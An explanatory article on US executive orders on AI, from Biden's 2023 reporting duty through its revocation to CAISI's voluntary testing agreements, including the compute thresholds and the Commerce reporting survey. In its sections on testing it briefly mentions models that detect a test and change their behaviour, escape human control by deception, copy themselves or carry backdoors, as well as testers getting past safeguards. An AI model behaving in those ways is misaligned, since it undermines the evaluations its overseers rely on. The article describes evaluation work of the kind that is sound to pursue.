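# US executive orders on AI and the external evaluation of frontier models

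## Executive orders, frontier models and outside testing

Since 2023, US presidents have used executive orders, which are written directives to federal agencies, to decide whether anyone outside an AI company tests its most capable models, who does the testing and on what terms. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 (Executive Order 14110) required developers of the most capable models to report their own test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (Executive Order 14148), the day he returned to office. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order (Executive Order 14409) under which developers may choose to give the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities. In September 2026 he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on outside auditors. Congress has not made outside testing compulsory, so it depends heavily on what a president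 can order under existing law.

### What an executive order is

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the President a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction written for the Congressional Research Service, traces the practice to George Washington, who asked the heads of his departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. Lawyers now accept the power as part of the office. But an order has legal force only if it draws on Article II of the Constitution, which gives the President the executive power, or on power that Congress has delegated by statute.

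Since 1962, the drafting of executive orders has followed a procedure that President Kennedy set in one such order. The White House budget office circulates a draft to the agencies it concerns, the Justice Department's lawyers check its form and legality, and the President signs. Richards reports that three drafts and three rounds of comments are common. Skipping these steps has no legal consequence, and presidents have skipped them for some important orders.

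Executive orders bind government officials. A 1957 House committee study, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001), found that orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". An AI developer, for example, breaks no law by ignoring an instruction from the President to the Secretary of Commerce. The 2023 order did not bind all officials, because its definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

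An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it without consulting anyone. Richards gives the example of a notice that federal contractors had to post, telling workers they need not join a union. The first President Bush required it in 1992, Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, the second President Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009. The 2023 AI order lasted less than fifteen months. Regulations that an agency has issued under an order are harder to undo, because the agency must normally follow a separate procedure to repeal them. Congress can also write an order's terms into statute, after which no president can undo them alone.

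### How an order reaches a company

One way an executive order can bind companies is by using an existing statute. When the COVID-19 pandemic threatened meat supplies in April 2020, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defence, and gave the relevant powers to the Secretary of Agriculture. Biden used the same act to support the reporting duty in the 2023 order. In both cases the obligation on companies came from the statute, and the order only decided who would use it and for what.

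The government is also a very large customer. *Building and Construction Trades Department, AFL-CIO v. Allbaugh*, a 2002 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (reproduced by FindLaw), shows how much influence that gives a president. President George W. Bush had ordered agencies neither to require nor to forbid union agreements on construction projects the agencies funded. Maryland had planned to require such an agreement for its share of a new bridge over the Potomac. The Federal Highway Administration cited the order in rejecting the state's bid documents, and Maryland awarded the contract without the agreement. The unions lost their place in the project even though the order was addressed only to federal agencies.

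The court upheld that order because the government was managing its own money. It distinguished an earlier Clinton order, which it had struck down because companies could lose all federal business over how they treated strikers on work unrelated to the government. Both cases concerned labour law, so they do not settle anything about AI. But they suggest that an agency can fairly easily demand test results for a model it is buying, and would have more trouble demanding them for every model the supplier makes. Trump's order of 23 July 2025 (Executive Order 14319) already sets conditions on the language models that agencies buy.

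Finally, an agency can ask developers for access to their models, though a developer that dislikes the terms can decline. NIST, the government's standards and measurement agency, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier company and did not provide for making the test results public.

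### The closing clauses

Modern executive orders tend to end with the same few sentences, each of which has practical effects. In the June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), these sentences make up section 5.

Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". In *Allbaugh*, the D.C. Circuit explained that such a phrase requires an agency to do what the President wants if it lawfully can, but to follow the statute if a statute forbids it. The order therefore gives agencies no new legal powers. The phrase also makes an order harder to challenge as a whole, since a court can presume that agencies will act lawfully until one of them does not.

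In *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025), the Supreme Court let Trump's order telling agencies to prepare large staff cuts and reorganisations proceed after a trial judge had blocked it. Justice Sotomayor agreed that a president cannot restructure agencies against the will of Congress, but she joined the majority because the order called for plans "consistent with applicable law" and the plans themselves were not yet before the Court. Justice Jackson dissented, giving more weight to the trial judge's evidence than to that phrase. The judge had read more than 1,400 pages of sworn statements from the challengers and a single declaration from the government, and had found plans to dismiss more than half the staff of many agencies.

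This wording does not always shield an order from review. When cities and counties sued over an order to cut off federal funds to places that limit their help with immigration enforcement, a trial court held that it could review the order despite the wording (the opinion is also on FindLaw). The order plainly commanded action, and the plaintiffs did not have to wait for that action before suing.

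"Subject to the availability of appropriations" means that the order itself provides no funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains that the Antideficiency Act bars an agency from spending or committing more than Congress has given it, and that a separate statute limits each sum to the purposes for which Congress granted it. An agency must therefore fund a new task from its existing budget. The June 2026 order, for example, told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, but the Congressional Research Service noted a month later that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in the coming financial year.

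Under the last of the standard clauses, the order creates no right that a person could enforce against the government. The D.C. Circuit applied this clause in *Moyar v. United States Department of Defense* (2024). Mark Moyar, a former official, wanted the records behind decisions about his security clearance, and a 1995 order on classified information seemed to entitle him to them. The court held that he could not sue under the order because it contained the clause. But it sent the case back because the Defense Department had its own rules on clearances, one of which mentions a "right" to request such records, and the trial judge had not considered whether Moyar could rely on those rules.

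A developer therefore has no claim under the June 2026 order if the government misses a deadline or refuses to assess its model. A regulation or a signed confidentiality agreement might give the developer one.

Opponents can still sue on the grounds that an order is itself unlawful. *Reviewing Presidential Orders*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, reports that opponents used to wait until an agency acted and then sue the agency, but began routinely challenging orders directly in 2017. The article proposes that courts hear early challenges only to legally binding orders, and that they consider an order's practical effect as well as its wording when deciding whether it is binding. Under that approach, a voluntary scheme would be hard to challenge unless officials began to treat it as compulsory.

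### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. That level rises as more capable models are released, which makes the term awkward to write into an executive order. The two presidents dealt with this problem differently.

The 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, useful for many purposes and containing at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

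The June 2026 order uses the term "covered frontier models" and defines it by cyber capability alone. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified threshold. A model with strong virology skills and mediocre hacking skills could have met the 2023 definition but would not meet the 2026 one.

### Four kinds of test

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. To measure hacking ability, a tester might give several models the same hundred programs, each with a hidden flaw, and count how many flaws each model finds and exploits. The scores can be compared across models, which is useful to a government that needs to set a threshold, but they depend on how much time, how many attempts and what tools the tester allowed. A high score is good evidence of ability if the answers were not in the model's training data, while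 a low score is weaker evidence because a better set-up might have raised it.

The 2023 order defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually by a team that behaves as an adversary would. The team has no fixed list of tasks. It tries to make the model do harm or fail in ways nobody has written down in advance, and the developer repairs the faults it finds. Those faults give little idea of how many remain, since another team with other skills might have found different ones.

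Tests of safeguards assume that the model is capable of harm and examine the measures meant to prevent it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious use. The tester tries to get past these safeguards and records how many hours and how much expertise it took, and whether a single trick produced many kinds of dangerous answer. Capability benchmarks don't measure this protection, which can be strong in a model that scores as very dangerous and weak in a less capable one.

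An audit of procedures checks whether a company has kept its commitments, such as those in its published safety policy. The auditor uses documents, logs and interviews to find out whether staff ran the promised tests before release, whether someone with the power to delay the release saw the results, and who can copy the model's weights, the file of parameters that anyone could use to run it. A company with a lax policy can pass such an audit while selling a risky model, so the standard matters at least as much as how carefully the auditor applies it.

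### Who tests, and with what access

Some outside evaluators are government bodies. Their staff can hold security clearances and check a model's output against classified information about real weapons or attacks. These bodies may also have interests of their own. For example, an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks could use the abilities it is measuring.

Contractors and research centres often have the most technical expertise. They include universities, specialist firms and nonprofits such as METR, a Californian group that measures what AI agents can do on their own. They work for a government, for a developer or on grants, and before a release they see only what the developer allows.

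When a developer pays for an audit, it chooses the auditor and agrees the scope of the work with them. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but the law sets rules on who may do that work and how independent they must be. Without such rules, an auditor that finds problems has to consider whether reporting them could lose it the next contract.

Evaluators with the lowest level of access use the product as any customer would. This is enough to run many benchmarks and to attack the model's safeguards, but the findings come after the model is public. With pre-release access, evaluators can do the same work while the developer can still make changes, though the version they test may differ from the one released.

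The evaluator also needs a version without safeguards to learn what a model can do at its most dangerous, because a model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero on that task even if it could have written one. Some evaluators also study the model's written reasoning or internal workings, for example to check whether it detected the test and changed its behaviour. Auditors mainly need the developer's internal records and may never use the model itself.

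Companies have reasons not to join the June 2026 scheme. The Congressional Research Service expects developers who join to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. It also warns that collecting these details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### The agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops standards and methods of measurement and does not regulate companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models under agreements with their developers.

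The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. (Since September 2025 the Defense Department has also used the name Department of War, which appears in the June 2026 order.) The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal networks and can issue binding instructions to the agencies that run them. It also advises the operators of hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure.

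The Treasury manages the government's finances and works with banks on their cybersecurity. The Energy Department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile and a network of national laboratories, most of them run by contractors. Scientists at these laboratories can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is actually dangerous.

### The orders

The White House's *AI Action Plan* page lists nine orders from February 2019 to July 2025, some on subjects unrelated to testing, such as schools and data-centre permits. The list includes the order that revoked Biden's order but omits Biden's order itself. The table includes only the orders that relate to outside testing or to who may require it, and adds two later ones. One of these concerns state AI laws, and the law firm Pillsbury connects it with the Justice Department's intervention in a lawsuit against Colorado's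 rules on algorithmic discrimination.

| Date | Number | Title | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | 14110 | Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence | Made developers report test results to the government |
| 20 January 2025 | 14148 | Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions | Revoked the 2023 order |
| 23 January 2025 | 14179 | Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence | Began a review of what agencies had done under the 2023 order |
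| 23 July 2025 | 14319 | Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government | Set conditions on language models that agencies buy |
| 11 December 2025 | 14365 | Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence | Opposed state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome |
| 2 June 2026 | 14409 | Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security | Called for a voluntary, classified review of models with strong cyber capabilities |

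## The 2023 order: developers must report their test results

Trump signed two orders on AI in his first term, and neither dealt with testing frontier models. The order of 11 February 2019 (Executive Order 13859) promoted research, gave AI researchers more access to government data and computers, and asked NIST for a plan on technical standards. The order of 3 December 2020 (Executive Order 13960) set principles for federal agencies' use of AI and told them to list the systems they used. The Biden administration took up outside testing in 2023, starting with promises it negotiated with AI companies.

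### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the first, they committed to "internal and external red-teaming", with help from independent experts, for every major release within the commitments' scope. The tests were to cover a model's ability to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to hack, to control physical equipment and to copy itself, as well as social harms such as bias. The companies also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to publish their safety evaluations as far as they responsibly could.

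The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model already released, so a company could release a new model as capable as GPT-4 without outside testing and not violate them. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in comments published by CNAS (2023) that, beyond testing, there should probably be limits on how widely a developer can distribute a model that could threaten national security.

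More companies signed in September 2023, but to a different text. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered any model more powerful than the signing company's best existing model, whereas under the July wording, a firm whose models trailed GPT-4 might never have had to test anything. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, and Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House's AI* (2024) reported that experts were sceptical of the pledges because there was no strong means of enforcing them.

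In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had strongly supported the commitments and hoped they would lead to something binding. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In its July announcement, it also said it was preparing an executive order, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a tracker of AI laws and policies. Biden signed that order three months later.

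### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these models largely by what they could do, which nobody can measure before training, but the words "intent" and "potential" meant that a company had to report while it was still planning a model.

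The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training, including how the company protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests based on guidance from NIST, and what the company had done to improve safety

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they developed models.

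Until NIST wrote the guidance, the order required companies to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: making biological weapons easier to develop or obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

A company that had done no such tests had no results to report. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the order did not compel companies to red-team their models or secure them, but expected the reporting duty to push companies strongly to do both, because a blank report would look irresponsible.

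Section 4.2 did not set a standard that models had to pass. A developer had to report alarming test results, but it could still release the model without government approval. The section also gave the government no right to run its own tests on the model, so officials saw only what the developer had found, which might be very little if its testers had not tried hard.

The order set no safety standard that AI systems had to meet before release, but Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said in an interview reported by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar". Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, told an audience at Stanford that month that her department would review the safety data. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have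 to Warn the US Government* noted that she did not say what the government might do in response.

### The thresholds

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger the reporting duty and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the numerical thresholds in the order applied.

| What had to be reported | Threshold in the 2023 order |
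|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in a single data centre, with machines networked at over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. The thresholds for models apply to the total number of operations in a training run, while the threshold for clusters is a speed. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler give the speed of one widely used chip, Nvidia's A100, as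 312 trillion operations per second, so a cluster would have needed about 320,000 A100s to reach the threshold.

A developer can estimate a model's training total in advance with a standard rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

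A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. If a developer trains a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12, or 9 × 10^25 operations. This is just under the general threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer would have had to report it. The model passes the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula counts only those. Such a model with 1 trillion parameters in total can therefore train on far more text before it reaches the threshold.

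The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. A dense model with 20 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 830 billion tokens of mainly biological data.

The general threshold was higher than any model then known had reached. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it, though one biological model was estimated to exceed the lower threshold for biological models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first general model above 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump had revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 operations, low enough to cover several existing models. Heim and Koessler saw an advantage in the higher American threshold, because the dangers of models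 beyond the current frontier are the hardest to predict. The drawback was that it could miss risky models below the threshold.

### Why the order counted operations

The order's drafters needed a criterion that a company could apply before it knew what its model could do. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute, the total number of operations used in training, was the best measure available. Developers plan large training runs carefully because of the expense, so they can calculate the figure beforehand. A company that rents out computers can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Using this measure also spares small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in computing even at optimistic rental prices.

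The link between computing and danger has several steps. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computing used in training and how well a model predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to do better at other tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them. Each step is imperfect. The harm a model can do also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

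Training methods also improve, so a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, for example by training it further on selected examples or giving it tools. According to research that Heim and Koessler cite, such additions can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the reporting threshold, could perform like one trained with 10^26. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set their thresholds lower to allow for this. They doubted that such additions would let a small model overtake one trained with hundreds or thousands of times more compute.

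Computing used after training poses a harder problem. A model can produce many answers and keep the best, or reason at length before it responds. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if it does more work on each question. A threshold for training compute would miss that model. The paper also lists ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to build a frontier model below the threshold, such as further training a smaller existing model or reusing parts of earlier ones.

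Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the biological threshold made sense, because researchers had published little on scaling laws for specialised biological tools, whose abilities depend more on data quality. These tools also need about a hundred times less computing than general models, so a low threshold could cover many developers.

They concluded that a compute threshold should select models for closer examination, and that capability tests should then determine what safeguards each one needs. The 2023 order fits the first part of that advice, since it required developers to report on models above a compute threshold, but it did not require any particular safeguard in response to test results.

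### Guidance from NIST and tests by the Energy Department

Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines to help developers red-team their models, especially dual-use foundation models. These guidelines did not cover AI used as a component of national security systems. NIST also had to extend its existing guides on AI risk and secure software to cover generative AI, and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biology.

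By the July 2024 deadline, NIST had published final versions of the two extended guides. The guidelines on misuse of dual-use foundation models were still a draft for public comment, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). This draft, from the new AI Safety Institute at NIST, advised developers on how to prevent people from using their models to cause harm. The red-team results that section 4.2 required were meant to follow NIST's guidance, so companies followed the interim rule for at least the first six months of reporting. Their results would have been hard to compare, since each company chose its own tests.

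The Energy Department's task was closer to external evaluation. It had to build tools to check whether models could produce information useful for nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or for attacks on critical infrastructure and energy supplies. The tools also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of current abilities, so they would not be outdated as soon as a better model appeared. The department also had to develop safeguards against the same threats and consult private laboratories and outside evaluators where appropriate.

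The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024) reports that by October 2024 the department had used its tools to test models' risk to nuclear security. It does not name the models or give the results. The order did not give the department the right to demand a model from a developer, so the department needed the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one.

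### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department administered the reporting requirement through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. By October, companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*. Since no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations by then, the test results probably came from smaller or unfinished models.

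The bureau proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It would have worked in these steps:

1. Each quarter, a company emails the bureau if it is carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, is acquiring a large cluster, or plans to do either in the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, covers plans up to 15 October.
2. The bureau replies with questions about training, the security of the weights, red-team results and other safety matters.
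3. The company has 30 days to answer. If the bureau finds the answers incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them, and it has seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this each quarter, and can stop after seven such quarters in a row.

The proposal settled some technical points that the order had left open. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and the bureau counted that as two operations. Counting it as one would have halved every total, and the example model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have fallen below the reporting threshold, at 6 × 10^25 operations. The bureau also counted later stages of training, including learning from human feedback. Heim and Koessler had advised against this because those stages usually added only about one per cent to the total and developers repeat them many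 times.

The proposal raised the networking speed in the threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them with ample resources. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

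The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, so its reasons for wanting the information concerned defence. It said the government needed to know whether military suppliers could obtain capable models, whether those models were reliable enough for equipment where a fault could kill someone, and whether they could withstand hackers. It also wanted warning of abilities that hostile states or terrorists might use. Critics disputed whether the Act could support a duty to report.

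The Defense Production Act would have kept companies' answers confidential. It bars publication of such information unless the President finds that withholding it would harm national defence. The same protection applied to the bureau's surveys, which helps explain why the public knows that companies reported test results but not what the results were.

Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as a proposal that never took effect. All reports under section 4.2 therefore came through the survey.

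The order also directed the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. This provision relied on the President's emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act. The department had drafted the rule by January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), but this rule too remained a draft.

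*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) nevertheless treats the 2023 order as a precedent, arguing that it proved that reporting based on computing power is workable for both governments and cloud providers. The survey supports the claim about governments. The evidence on cloud providers is thinner because the rule on foreign customers never took effect. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has tested how accurate such reports would be if a developer tried to hide a training run.

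### The AI Safety Institute

The order did not mention an AI safety institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced one in London two days after Biden signed the order, while visiting for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. The department also formed a consortium of about 280 members to work on AI safety.

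The institute could not compel a company to hand over a model. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind between the US government and AI developers. The agreements provided for access to new models and joint research on how to measure capabilities and risks and reduce those risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

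The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024), but OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to sign them. Both companies were under regulatory scrutiny, and California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*, 2024). A record of cooperating with a federal testing body could help them argue that stricter laws were unnecessary.

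These agreements gave the government access to models before release, which the order's reporting duty did not. By the end of October 2024 the institute had completed pre-release testing of one advanced model. That month Biden also signed a national security memorandum, a directive to the agencies concerned with defence and intelligence. The memorandum made the institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models and told it to work with the intelligence agencies. By then the government could compel a developer to report its own tests, but it needed the developer's consent to run any itself.

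### Objections and replies

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, called the order a red-tape wish list on the day Biden signed it, and warned that it would keep new competitors out of the market. The reporting duty gave little reason to expect that in the short run. It did not apply to start-ups that could not spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run, and the Bureau of Industry and Security found that small firms generally did not have enough computing power to reach the thresholds.

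The objection would have become stronger over time. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so smaller and smaller firms can reach a fixed threshold. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The order let the Secretary of Commerce change the threshold, but raising it would have exempted models that improved methods had made more capable without more computing.

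Other critics objected to any use of computing thresholds, including Omaar (2024) in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had argued earlier that year that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that such thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the thresholds' modest purpose. They argued that the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only had to write a report, a small burden in return for early notice of a dangerous one. This is a fair defence of the 2023 order, which attached few consequences to the threshold, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of dangerous models that stay below it.

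In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the whole order because, they said, it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The complaint about left-wing ideas had little to do with test reports. The order also committed the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights" in its AI policy, and it gave agencies more than a hundred tasks in its first year, on subjects from housing and education to patents.

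The Biden White House answered the charge about innovation by citing the order's benefits to researchers and businesses, such as a pilot programme that had given more than 150 research teams computing power and other AI resources. The platform did not distinguish the reporting duty from the rest of the order, and it proposed no other way for the government to learn developers' test results.

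## Revocation and voluntary testing, January 2025 to March 2026

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 actions of the Biden administration, including the 2023 order on AI. The AI order was number 59, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The document gives no reason related to AI. Its opening section, which sets out the policy behind the revocations, covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation.

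Three days later Trump signed an order on AI alone. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the policies it was removing as "barriers to American AI innovation" and declared that US policy was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave three of Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify any actions that obstructed the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime.

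### What lapsed and what remained

Developers' duty to report their test results ended on 20 January 2025, as did the Commerce Department's work on a permanent rule, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Companies also no longer had to tell the government about their training runs, the security of their model weights or their large computing clusters. The President could end the reporting duty with a signature because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had not finished its rule, which would have been harder to undo than the order.

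The statutes behind the order remained in force, so a later president could still invoke the Defense Production Act to ask for the same reports. The draft rule on foreign customers of US cloud companies relied on emergency powers under a national emergency that President Obama had declared over malicious hacking on 1 April 2015 (Executive Order 13694). In March 2025, Trump informed the Speaker of the House that the emergency was still in effect.

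Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that recommendations and reports completed under the revoked order would also probably stay in place unless agencies made an effort to replace them. The 78 cancelled actions did not include the national security memorandum of October 2024, which had put the AI Safety Institute at the centre of the government's model testing. But Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which ones to rescind.

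People who had followed the 2023 order disagreed about what would come next. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked in the Biden White House, expected companies to pause safety measures and perhaps resist working with safety institutes. He told IAPP that the industry had long argued it could adopt good practices voluntarily, and that the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment" on that claim. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution expected more continuity, partly because he thought the new administration would not want advanced models to reach China. Kerry's prediction proved more accurate on government testing, although for some months it did not seem so.

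### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The revocation did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, but in February 2025 news broke that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The government was dismissing probationary employees first, and Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) explained that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. Vice President JD Vance had just told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The institute's staff were not invited to the summit. Fortune (2025) judged that the institute was "effectively done for".

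That judgement was premature. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The list of duties that followed kept most of the testing work. CAISI would:

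- sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security
- compare the capabilities of American and foreign AI systems, and check adversaries' systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour
- develop security guidelines with the rest of NIST, and help industry to write voluntary standards
- work out evaluation methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
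- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology

CAISI's evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Biden administration had addressed a wider range of risks. The 2023 commitments covered bias, and both the commitments and the 2023 order covered models that copy themselves. Lutnick's wording did not forbid CAISI to study these, but a risk that nobody has yet demonstrated would be hard to fit under it. The word "unclassified" was also a limit, because it left open which agency would lead tests that used classified information.

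Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the announcement. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described it as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. That description fits the testing well but the international work less so, because opposing other countries' regulations was a new task.

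### The testing agreements

The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in force. The revocation did not affect their terms because the agreements were voluntary and did not depend on the reporting duty. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gave an update on the company's work with the centre and its British counterpart. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presented the collaboration as a task that Trump had set.

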